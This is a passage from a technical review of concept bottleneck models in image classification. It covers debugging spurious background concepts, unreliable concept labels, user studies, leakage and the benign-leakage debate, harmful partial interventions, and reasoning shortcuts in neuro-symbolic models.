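When a misleading factor does have a unit, the obvious repair is to delete that unit. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested this on two kinds of CBM that do not need human concept labels. The first, a post-hoc CBM, had roughly 10 to 30 concepts described in words. The second, PIP-Net, learns 100 to 200 concepts as typical image patches, so a person judges each concept by looking at the patches that activate it most. Both models can have units for backgrounds such as a beach or bamboo.

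Deletion can fail because other units carry the same signal. Suppose the "lake" unit has the value L, and the "webbed feet" unit has the value F + 0.5L, where F comes from the feet. If both have a weight of 2 for "waterbird", the score is 2L + 2(F + 0.5L), or 3L + 2F. Deleting "lake" leaves L + 2F, so a third of the lake's influence remains. If the developers then retrain the label predictor on the same photographs, it can recover more of that influence by giving "webbed feet" a larger weight.

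Deleting the lake concept may also leave the model unable to identify the bird, because a model that relied on the lake may have given almost no weight to the beak and feet.

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data as well. It first records each training image's scores for the deleted concepts, which estimate how much lake or beach the image contains. It then makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between label and background. Next, it trains a classifier to estimate the probability η that a combination of label and background scores came from the shuffled copy, and gives each image the weight η/(1 − η).

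Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and 90% of each type appear on the expected background. Waterbirds on water make up 45% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled copy, so their weight is 25/45, or 0.56. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the real data and 25% of the copy, so their weight is 25/5, or 5. After weighting, both groups count equally, and the background no longer helps to predict the label.

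The last step adds a patch or a faint picture of a deleted concept to images with low weights. For example, it might mix some bamboo into an image of a waterbird on a lake and leave the label unchanged. The developers then retrain the model on the weighted and altered images.

Six people each chose which concepts to delete. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

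| Model and data | Original | Deletion only | Deletion and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net a little and harmed the post-hoc CBM, probably because the CBM had few other concepts to use. Ordinary retraining reintroduced the backgrounds through differently named concepts, with "water" among the five most important concepts for waterbirds and "bamboo" among those for landbirds. After CBDebug, the top five concepts for each class all described the bird.

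The results for the post-hoc CBM vary a lot. On Waterbirds, CBDebug's standard deviation was 16 percentage points. Weighting the images without altering them did slightly better than CBDebug, at 55.6%. When a language model chose the concepts to delete, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, the AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

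For the post-hoc CBM, the researchers retrained only the label predictor, so the concept units still responded to the same things. If the "olive crown" unit partly responded to forest before the retraining, it still did afterwards. The improved worst-group accuracy shows that the model relied less on backgrounds overall. A list of bird concepts is weaker evidence, because the names would look equally good whether or not the units partly responded to backgrounds.

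An expert can also delete a relevant concept. In *Measuring What Matters*, CBMs sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, and whether a robot has knees is relevant to its type. The encoder detected knees no better than chance, so someone might reasonably remove the concept's weight. Doing this raised accuracy at first. But when the researchers then corrected all the concepts, accuracy improved by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 in the unedited model, which ended up more accurate. The weights alone could not show whether the concept was irrelevant or the encoder was just bad at detecting it.

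### When the concept labels are wrong

Comparing a concept score with its label shows an error only if the label is right. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that enforcing noisy concept labels too strictly can carry the annotators' errors into the bottleneck. This matters most when another model supplies the labels.

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared the reference labels of Shapes3D, CelebA and CUB with labels from CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. In the table, precision is the share of reported concepts that are present, and recall is the share of present concepts that the model reports.

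| Source of labels | Shapes3D (precision / recall) | CelebA (precision / recall) | CUB (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The simplest pictures got the worst labels, which Debole and colleagues suspect is because drawings of coloured solids are unlike the photographs these models were trained on. They left out larger models because of the cost, so the figures may understate what a stronger labeller could do.

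A CBM can predict labels well even when its concept predictions are poor, so a developer who checks only the labels can miss the problem. On Shapes3D, the task was to say whether a picture contained a red pill-shaped object. A label-free CBM reached an F1 score of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a CBM trained on reference labels. But its average concept AUC was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the other model. An AUC worse than guessing is odd, so the gap between the models is more reliable than the exact value.

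Debole and colleagues illustrate a further problem with a hypothetical model that predicts the sex of celebrities. Its "young" unit also encodes the name of a basketball team visible in the photograph, and the team name raises the score for "male". Checking the "young" unit against the face would not reveal this, because the unit is correct about the face and the layer has no unit for basketball teams. Although the example is invented, they measured leakage on CelebA in every model they tested, including the one trained on human labels.

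The choice of labelled images can matter even when the labels are good. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts shared by two image collections, with one vector per concept from each collection. Most vectors predicted their concept well, but the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. The "box" unit in a post-hoc CBM could therefore be quite different depending on which collection was used to build it.

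### Concepts that are hard to learn, and explanations that are hard to follow

An explanation such as "it is a bathroom because there is a shower" suggests that the model recognises showers first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts are easier to learn than the classes they explain. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on features from an ImageNet network and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept was. For CUB, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. A scene classifier scored 43.3% for "bathroom", and the five concepts that best explained its answer all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

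The comparison favours the classes, because a network trained for the task predicted them, while a linear classifier on general-purpose features predicted the concepts. CBM encoders trained on majority-voted labels predict bird concepts much better than this classifier did. Even so, the result suggests that encoders infer concepts from the species partly because the species may be easier to recognise.

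Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how people use such explanations by asking 125 online workers to mark which concepts were present in an image and then guess which of four classes a model had predicted. With 8 concepts, participants found 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per image. With 32, they found 56.8% and took 46 seconds. They guessed the model's prediction correctly about 64% of the time regardless of the number of concepts, barely better than the 60% reached by people who saw only example images for each class. The usual bird CBM has 112 concepts, but 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64.

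### Do people make better decisions with a concept layer?

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) kept explanations short by giving their CBMs only six concepts. In the first of two studies, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the second, 342 participants told two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest". The researchers expected the emails to be familiar but their concepts partly subjective, and the birds to be unfamiliar but their concepts objective.

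Each participant classified ten items and received one of four kinds of support: none, the model's predicted label, the label with the six concepts, or the label with concepts that they could switch on and off to see how the prediction changed. The model was right about eight of the ten items. Participants received no feedback on their answers. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
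|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. For sparrows, people did better than with no support when they saw either version with concepts, but not when they saw the label alone. Neither version was significantly better than the label alone. Concepts did help with emails the model got wrong. On these, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

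Participants who could edit concepts mostly used the feature as intended. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Sparrow classifications were more accurate when participants had changed at least one concept (88%) than when they had changed none (79%), but email classifications showed no such difference.

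About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding these people raised accuracy in the editable condition of the sparrow study to 86%, significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). The paper's claim that CBMs can beat support without concepts in overall accuracy rests on this comparison, which is weak evidence because the researchers removed the least active people from one condition and kept their counterparts in the other. Bogani and colleagues accept that motivation may explain part of the gain, but point out that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study.

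The sparrow study also had favourable conditions, because the researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the concept labels by hand. In both studies, people who had edited concepts agreed less strongly than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. They may have been reacting sensibly to seeing its mistakes, though overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

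### What the vocabulary leaves out

People can only correct a concept that is on the list. *Measuring What Matters* shows what happens when a relevant concept is missing, using pictures of robots whose type depends partly on whether their feet are flat or pointy. There are ten kinds of foot, and six of them appeared in the training pictures. One concept list had an entry for each of those six but none for "flat" or "pointy". In the test pictures, 40% of the robots had a kind of foot not seen in training, so for those robots all six entries were correctly "absent".

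With every concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others. With a single concept for flat or pointy feet, the figures were 91% and 93%. A reader would find no wrong scores in the first model's concept layer. Concept embedding models can pass on more than the listed concepts. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could recover the foot shape from these models' vectors with 99% accuracy, but the label predictor had learned from other feet and made little use of this information.

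A larger vocabulary would help only if it contained the misleading factor under a recognisable name. *AnyBottle* (2026) presents a method for training a CBM to imitate an existing network, and warns that a faithful copy may reproduce the network's shortcuts instead of exposing them. A person can notice the shortcut if the copy has a unit called "beach" with a large weight for "waterbird", but if the same information is spread over units named after beaks and feathers, the explanation will look as if the model identified the bird by its anatomy.

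The concept layer can reveal that a named concept is affecting the label when it should not, and it can expose a wrong concept score if someone can check the picture. With enough labelled examples, it can also separate encoder errors from label-predictor errors. It cannot reveal the influence of a background that has no unit, extra information inside a correctly scored unit, or a mistake that the concept labels share. Reasoning shortcuts can also go unnoticed when there are no concept labels to check them against. Finding these problems requires evidence from outside the layer, such as changing the cuckoo's background to a coffee shop or measuring accuracy separately for waterbirds on land.

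## Is extra information in the concept layer always harmful?

A CBM can lose most of its accuracy when leaked information is removed, as Almudévar and colleagues found with their Minimal CBMs on the robot-arm pictures. Researchers disagree about whether a developer should accept such a loss.

Most researchers who study leakage want to remove it. They argue that it makes interventions unpredictable, because correcting the beak score may also erase information about migration. Havasi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that leakage corrupts the concept predictions and weakens people's ability to intervene on them. Critics also argue that someone who reads the concept scores cannot reconstruct why the model chose a species, because the label predictor may be using information that no concept name describes. Mahinpei and colleagues called the resulting interpretations "misleading".

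Espinosa Zarlenga replied in a position paper at ICML 2026. He accepts that leakage can be harmful but denies that it always is. His main premise is that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that receives only the listed concepts must therefore lose accuracy.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) shows the size of the loss by comparing models trained on full and shortened concept lists. The table gives label accuracy for birds (CUB) and for the 50 animal species of AwA2.

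| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM (joint) | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Standard network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

The ordinary CBM lost between 11 and 15 percentage points when the concept list shrank, even though joint training allowed it to leak unlisted information. The hybrid and embedding models, which have much more room for such information, lost at most about 2 points.

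Espinosa Zarlenga also assumes, citing user studies, that people will not give up much accuracy for interpretability. How much they will give up depends on their purpose. Someone who wants to identify a species correctly will prefer the leaky model, but someone checking whether a model relies on backgrounds may learn more from a less accurate one whose answers they can trace.

### Benign leakage

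Espinosa Zarlenga proposes keeping the extra information but putting it where interventions do not disturb it. He calls this benign leakage and defines it by two conditions, sufficiency and localisation.

Suppose a zoo gives each bird one fish for having a hooked beak and ten for being large. Half the birds have hooked beaks, half are large, and the two traits are independent. A CBM has to predict the number of fish (0, 1, 10 or 11) from a photograph, but its only named concept is "hooked beak". Knowing the beak leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the number of fish, which the photograph resolves by showing the bird's size.

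Write C̄ᵢ for the part of the concept layer that an intervention on concept i overwrites, and R for the parts that interventions leave alone, such as unnamed units. Sufficiency means that

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The untouched parts must supply all the label information that is in the input but not in the true concepts. In the zoo example, R must supply the 1 bit about size.

Localisation means that, for each concept i,

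I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the untouched part of concept i's own representation and "−i" stands for all the other concepts. The overwritable part must add as much label information to the rest of the layer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. In the zoo, the beak unit has to add 1 bit.

An unnamed unit that records only the bird's size meets both the sufficiency and localisation conditions. If it recorded the number of fish instead, sufficiency would still hold, but localisation would fail because the beak unit would add no information. The label predictor could then ignore the beak unit, in which case correcting that unit would not change the predicted label.

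Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage necessary but not sufficient for a model that is both accurate and responsive to corrections. Meeting the two conditions does not guarantee useful interventions. A hybrid CBM, for example, separates its named and unnamed units, but its label predictor may still learn to use mainly the unnamed ones.

### Training on corrected concepts

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. For each training example, the procedure replaces every predicted concept with its true value, reruns the label predictor and measures the label loss:

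L_int = average of −log P(y | g(x | C := c)).

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept layer after all the corrections. The weight λ_int sets the strength of the new term. As λ_int grows without limit, the method approaches independent training, in which the label predictor receives only true concepts. The extra run of the label predictor made a concept embedding model take about 10% longer to train.

A short proof connects this loss to sufficiency. After every correction, the label predictor receives the true concepts C and the untouched information R. The lowest cross-entropy it can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the label:

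H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training cannot change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data. It can therefore lower the loss only by raising I(Y; R | C), which is at most I(Y; X | C) because the encoder computes R from the input X. The proof assumes a label predictor flexible enough to reach the minimum. It also assumes that interventions already replace the concept information cleanly, so it does not show that this information is localised.

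Espinosa Zarlenga's hypothesis about localisation is that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions before complicated ones, so when training supplies the true state of the beak, encoding it again in R is extra work for no gain. As evidence, he took an ordinary network with no concept loss, picked 22 neurons in a late layer and overwrote them with the true values of 22 bird concepts when computing L_int. After training, correcting these neurons improved the network's answers, and they predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. This is striking for neurons without concept supervision, but it shows only that they contain the information, and other neurons may contain it too.

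With 22 bird concepts, some leaky designs hardly improved when the experimenter corrected their concepts. These included jointly trained CBMs that output logits, hybrid CBMs with 500 unnamed units, and concept embedding models trained without interventions. Adding L_int made all of them improve with correction, and Espinosa Zarlenga found the same for hybrid and embedding models on other datasets. The critics' claim is therefore too strong if they mean that leakage inevitably ruins interventions.

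### What shared weights say about reasoning

To answer the complaint about explanations, Espinosa Zarlenga compared a hybrid CBM trained with L_int against an independently trained CBM, which served as the clean model. Both had the same 22 concept units for birds, and the hybrid also had 500 unnamed units. The hybrid classified the species correctly in 73.3% of photographs, compared with 47.6% for the clean model. They predicted concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

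Both label predictors were linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could also compare their weights. For each species, he counted how many of the five units with the heaviest weights were the same in both models. The average was 4.31. Two clean models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the clean model. Five units picked at random from the hybrid's 522 would share about 0.05 with the clean model's five, so the overlap is far from accidental. He asks why people who call the clean model interpretable would not also call the hybrid interpretable.

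The overlap shows that L_int stops the unnamed units from displacing the most important concepts. Someone who reads the heaviest weights for "frigatebird" will see nearly the same concepts in both models. But the overlap does not show how much of the final score comes from those concepts. Suppose a species has a weight of 2 on each of five concepts and a weight of 0.1 on each of the 500 unnamed units. The five concepts have the heaviest weights, but they can add at most 10 to the score. The unnamed units add 50 if each has a value of 1, and their values can be higher.

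The accuracies suggest that the unnamed units matter a great deal. If 47.6% is about the best that the 22 concept scores can support, switching off the unnamed units would change a right answer to a wrong one in at least 26 of every 100 photographs.

In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) propose measuring this directly. They run a model once as usual and once with the unnamed units' values replaced by the same typical mixture from the training set for every photograph. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same. By the estimate above, Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid would score at most about 74%.

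Debot and Marra found low scores for models trained only for accuracy, even when the task was adding two handwritten digits. In that task, the concepts determine the answer, and some label predictors were flexible enough to compute it from the concepts alone. They also explain that a linear label predictor may use unnamed units even when no concept is missing, because the units can supply combinations that a weighted sum cannot express, such as whether exactly one of two concepts is true.

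Penalizing the model when its answers changed with the side-channel off reduced this reliance. In a linear model that classified whether celebrities looked young, several of the ten largest weights had been on unnamed units. The penalty shifted the large weights to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Debot and Marra also warn that a model can respond well to interventions while its side-channel still carries much of the label information, so good intervention results, such as those from L_int, do not answer the complaint about explanations.

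Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a clean model cannot fully explain its predictions if its concept list is incomplete. I think this confuses explaining the model's answer with explaining the bird's true species. A clean model's concept scores account for its answer, even a wrong one, because the label predictor receives nothing else. The scores cannot explain why the bird is really a raven and not a crow. The hybrid gets the raven right more often, but the reason may lie in an unnamed unit that could be responding to the bird's size or to the forest behind it. Espinosa Zarlenga treats such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks rather than a fault of CBMs. I agree that they don't originate with CBMs, but the chance to notice them is one of the main reasons to build a CBM.

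### A correction that makes the answer worse

The dispute moved on to the definition itself in October 2026, when Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency nearly holds. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, as is Christopher Banerji, who helped Parisini and colleagues develop their leakage scores.

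They define intervention harm as the average loss after a correction minus the average loss before it, with the unnamed units held fixed. A correction is harmful if this difference is above zero.

The zoo example fits the construction in their proof. Suppose the encoder misjudges the beak in 1% of photographs. The model has one unnamed unit, which outputs 1 if either the beak unit is at 1 or the bird is large, but not both. The label predictor recovers the bird's size by counting it as large if exactly one of the two units is at 1.

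A large bird with a straight beak should get ten fish. Suppose the encoder wrongly sets the beak unit to 1. Because the bird is also large, the unnamed unit outputs 0. The label predictor receives 1 and 0, treats the bird as large and predicts eleven fish, one too many. A keeper then corrects the beak unit to 0, but the unnamed unit stays at 0. The label predictor now receives two zeros, treats the bird as small and predicts no fish. The correction is accurate, but it increases the error from one fish to ten.

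The same thing happens whenever the encoder is wrong. With squared error, the loss on each mistake is 1 before the correction and 100 after it, so the average loss rises from 0.01 to 1.00. In general, if a large bird gets b extra fish and the encoder errs with probability p, the correction raises the average loss by (b² − 1)p, which grows without limit as b increases.

Yet the model comes close to meeting the definition of benign leakage. Localisation holds exactly, because the true beak concept carries 1 bit about the number of fish and the beak unit also adds 1 bit once the unnamed unit is known. Sufficiency requires the unnamed unit to add 1 bit about size once the true beak is known. It falls short by 0.08 bits, the entropy of the encoder's 1% chance of error. This shortfall disappears as p approaches zero, but the harm stays high if b is large enough.

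Both conditions concern what information the layer contains, and neither limits how the label predictor combines the units. Here, the meaning of the unnamed unit depends on the encoder's mistake, so correcting the mistake removes information the label predictor needs to interpret that unit.

The word "arbitrarily" depends partly on the choice of loss. In this construction, the correction replaces small errors with large ones, but 1% of answers are wrong both before and after it, so a user who counted only wrong answers would see no change. Training with L_int would also discourage this code, because an unnamed unit that recorded size would bring the loss after correction to zero. The theorem therefore shows that the two conditions do not guarantee that a model is safe to correct. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models cause such harm.

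### Correcting a few concepts at a time

L_int tests the model only after every concept has its true value, but few people would check 50 concepts for one photograph. Verghese and colleagues therefore tested models as concepts were corrected one by one. For CUB, they drew 80 lists of 50 concepts from the original 312 attributes and trained hybrid CBMs with 32 unnamed units on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and measured the average loss on 2,374 test photographs at each step.

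Without L_int, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. With L_int, full correction lowered it by 0.0019, as intended. But 91.2% of the sequences still passed through at least one state that was worse than making no corrections.

Their remedy adds a penalty for each step that makes things worse. During training, the procedure picks a random set S of concepts that already have their true values and one further concept i. If ℓ is the label loss for an example, the penalty is

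L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ after correcting S and i − ℓ after correcting S).

The procedure blocks this penalty's effect on the concept predictions, so training can reduce it only by changing the unnamed units and the label predictor. If no step in a sequence of corrections ever raised the average loss, no sequence could be harmful. However, 50 concepts allow 2⁵⁰ sets of corrections, and training samples only a few at a time.

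With both losses, the share of sequences that passed through a harmful state fell from 91.2% to 51.4%. These percentages include very small harms, because Verghese and colleagues counted any rise in the average loss above 0.00000001 as harmful. The worst rise they found in each model averaged 0.0054 with L_int alone, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the right species by 0.995, and 0.0004 with the new penalty. But these losses are averaged over all test photographs, so a correction could still do much more damage to the prediction for one bird.

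Species accuracy was about 78% under all three kinds of training. Concept predictions were slightly less accurate with the added losses, with a mean squared error of 0.141 without either loss, 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both. So the finding that L_int does not reduce concept accuracy did not fully hold for these models.

Harm was greater when the concept list left more of the species unexplained, which is the situation in which Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage. Verghese and colleagues found similar results on artificial data with five named concepts, where they could test all 120 orders of correction. Without either the L_int or the L_mono loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. L_int mainly reduced the harm that remained after full correction, while L_mono mainly reduced harm before all the concepts had been corrected.

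Their explanation is that a partial correction creates a combination that was rare or absent in the label predictor's training data, such as a corrected beak value beside an unnamed unit that was computed alongside the mistaken value. The same can happen without unnamed units if someone corrects "black wing" but leaves a related concept wrong.

### Leakage poisoning

The photograph itself can also be unlike anything in training. In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added black and white specks to test images and then corrected the concepts. An ordinary CBM with every concept corrected was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones. Each correction sets a unit to a fixed value, so once every concept is corrected, nothing from the noisy photograph reaches the label predictor.

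A concept embedding model did much worse on the noisy images even after the experimenters corrected every concept. The vector that a correction selects still comes from the noisy photograph. In two-dimensional projections of the concept layers, clean and noisy images formed separate clusters both before and after the corrections. The researchers use the term "leakage poisoning" for cases like this, where information that helps on familiar images becomes misleading on unfamiliar ones and the corrections do not remove it.

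One proposed minimum standard is bounded intervenability. After an expert corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as an ideal classifier that receives only those true values and no image. A model that fails this standard would be more accurate if it ignored the image and used only the corrected concepts.

MixCEM is designed to use leaked information only when an image resembles the training data. Each concept has one fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", and the encoder adds an adjustment computed from the image. The model multiplies this adjustment by 1 − H(p̂), where H(p̂) is the entropy of the predicted concept probability. At a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit and the adjustment disappears. At 0.95, the entropy is 0.29 bits and 71% of the adjustment remains. The encoder's concept predictions tended to be less certain on noisy images, which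 reduces the adjustment for those images. Training also drops adjustments at random and includes a loss computed from the fixed vectors with true concepts, a forerunner of L_int.

On clean bird images with 22 concepts, MixCEM was as accurate as a concept embedding model (both about 74.5%). On noisy images, it was the only leaky design that usually met the minimum standard. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and for some corrections on CelebA, which the researchers attributed to unreliable concept labels. Its protection against noise is limited, though. With noise in 5% of the pixels and no corrections, MixCEM's accuracy on the bird images was 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model.

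They also tested the birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, with an incomplete concept list. When the backgrounds changed and the experimenters corrected all the concepts, MixCEM's accuracy was over 10 percentage points higher than that of an embedding model trained specifically to benefit from interventions. But on several tasks with incomplete lists, corrections did not restore the accuracy MixCEM had on familiar images. The method also depends on someone being able to make the corrections. If an X-ray is too noisy for a radiologist to tell whether there is a bone spur, nobody can correct that concept, and some of the misleading information may still reach the label predictor.

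## Why can a model predict correctly from concepts with the wrong meaning?

Leakage is mostly a problem when the concept list is incomplete. A concept layer can also mislead when the list is complete and no unit carries extra information, because a unit can represent something other than the concept it is named after. This risk is greatest in models that learn concepts without concept labels.

### Stopping for a red light that isn't there

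Suppose a self-driving car estimates two concepts from a dashcam picture, "red light" and "pedestrian", and follows the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, otherwise go". The concept encoder is a neural network, but the label predictor is the rule, which the developers write in advance and do not train. This model is neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with logical rules.

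DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this kind, calculates the probability of "stop" by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations for which the rule requires the car to stop. If the encoder gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, the car can go only when neither is present. That combination has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the model predicts "stop" with a probability of 0.92.

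Developers usually train such models only on the labels, "stop" and "go", and rely on the rule to give the concepts their meaning. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can fail. If a picture shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, the car stops whether the encoder outputs "pedestrian" or "red light". The label loss is the same for both, so training does not favour the right one. The wrong one is a reasoning shortcut, which the paper defines as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

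More pictures would not help. A picture can show only a red light, only a pedestrian, both, or neither. The encoder must report "neither" correctly, or the car would stop on an empty road. But it can report each of the other three situations as any of those three, and the car will still stop. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 encoders that fit every possible picture, and 26 of them are wrong about at least one situation.

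A developer who only needs correct decisions under this one rule could ignore the problem. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) accept this but point out that people also want to read and reuse the concepts. Someone who checks why the car stopped for a pedestrian will see "red light" as the reason. The danger is greater if developers put the same encoder into an ambulance and add a rule that lets it pass red lights during emergencies. The ambulance would then drive on when there are people on the road.

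### Thirty-two encoders that fit every label

In a slightly larger example, two images each show a handwritten digit from 0 to 3, and the label is whether their sum is odd. One shared encoder reads both images, so it treats a 2 the same way in either position. The label predictor adds the two predicted digits and checks whether the result is odd. All 16 pairs of digits appear in training, but nobody labels the digits themselves.

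If an encoder gives every image of the same digit the same output, there are four possible outputs for each of four digits, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible encoders. Suppose the encoder's output for 0 is even. The sum 0 + 2 is even, so its output for 2 must be even. The sums 0 + 1 and 0 + 3 are odd, so its outputs for 1 and 3 must be odd. Each digit then has two possible outputs, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 encoders. If the output for 0 is odd instead, then by the same argument the output for 2 must be odd and the outputs for 1 and 3 must be even, which gives another 16.

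Exactly 32 encoders therefore predict every label correctly. Only one of them identifies the digits correctly, so the other 31 are reasoning shortcuts. The table sorts all 32 by how many different outputs each one uses.

| Different outputs | Encoders | Example | Information kept per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0→1, 1→0, 2→3, 3→2 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 16 | 0→0, 1→1, 2→0, 3→3 | 1.5 bits |
| 2 | 8 | 0→0, 1→1, 2→0, 3→1 | 1 bit |

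An encoder picked at random from the 32 would identify a digit correctly 25% of the time on average, no better than guessing. Perfect label accuracy in this task is therefore no evidence that the model can read digits.

In the first row's example, the encoder gets every digit wrong, which also makes interventions harmful. For a 2 and a 3, the model predicts the digits 3 and 2, adds them to get 5 and correctly predicts "odd". If someone corrects only the first digit to 2, the model adds 2 and 2 and predicts "even". Correcting the second digit as well restores the right label. In the last row's example, corrections never change the label because the encoder gets every digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) right.

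### Why compression favours the shortcut

Penalising extra information, a natural remedy for leakage, would make the problem worse here because it would favour an encoder that keeps only a digit's parity over one that identifies the digit. If the four digits are equally common, a digit has an entropy of 2 bits and its parity 1 bit. The label requires only parity, but an encoder can't keep less than that and still predict every label correctly. If it gave an even and an odd digit the same output, pairing each with the same third digit would produce identical pairs of outputs that need different labels.

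All 32 encoders have the same label loss, so any penalty on the total information in the units, however small, favours the eight that keep only 1 bit over the intended encoder, which keeps 2. Even without a penalty, training may favour encoders that keep less information. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) attributes many shortcuts to "simplicity bias", the same preference for simple solutions that Espinosa Zarlenga hoped would keep a concept from being encoded twice. In the parity task, this bias makes the encoder more likely to merge digits that the label does not distinguish.

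Minimal CBMs avoid the difficulty because their penalty and their concept loss both use concept labels. Without concept labels, a developer can only penalise the total information or the part that does not help predict the task label.

Tests for leakage miss this problem because they look for units that contain more than their concept. A unit affected by a shortcut may contain less than its concept or may have its values under the wrong names. In all 32 encoders, the true digit determines the output, so every unit is minimal in Almudévar and colleagues' sense. The measure from Makonnen and colleagues is zero because the true digits determine the label. The CTL score is also zero, because a single digit gives no information about the parity of the sum when the other digit is odd half the time.

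The eight encoders that keep only parity would fail a test for sufficiency, because each unit keeps only 1 of the 2 bits of information about its digit. But the encoder that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 would pass, because it keeps both bits and mutual information does not depend on how the values are labeled. It also satisfies locality, because each unit depends only on the image of its own digit. To notice the error, someone has to compare the outputs with the digits in the images.

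### What the number of shortcuts depends on

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues turned this kind of count into a general theorem for models with a fixed rule. Write g for the true concepts of an example, and β* for the rule that assigns a label to them. A map α describes what the encoder does at the level of concepts, by giving the predicted concepts for each g. In the parity task, g might be (2, 3), and α(g) would be (3, 2) for the encoder that swaps neighbouring digits. The number of shortcuts is

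(number of maps α with β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data) − 1.

The 1 stands for the intended map, which leaves every concept unchanged. The formula counts only deterministic shortcuts, in which the encoder predicts the same concepts for all images with the same true concepts. It assumes that the image determines the true concepts and that the true concepts determine the label. Under the first assumption, each such encoder corresponds to exactly one map α, so researchers can count maps between concepts and ignore the pixels.

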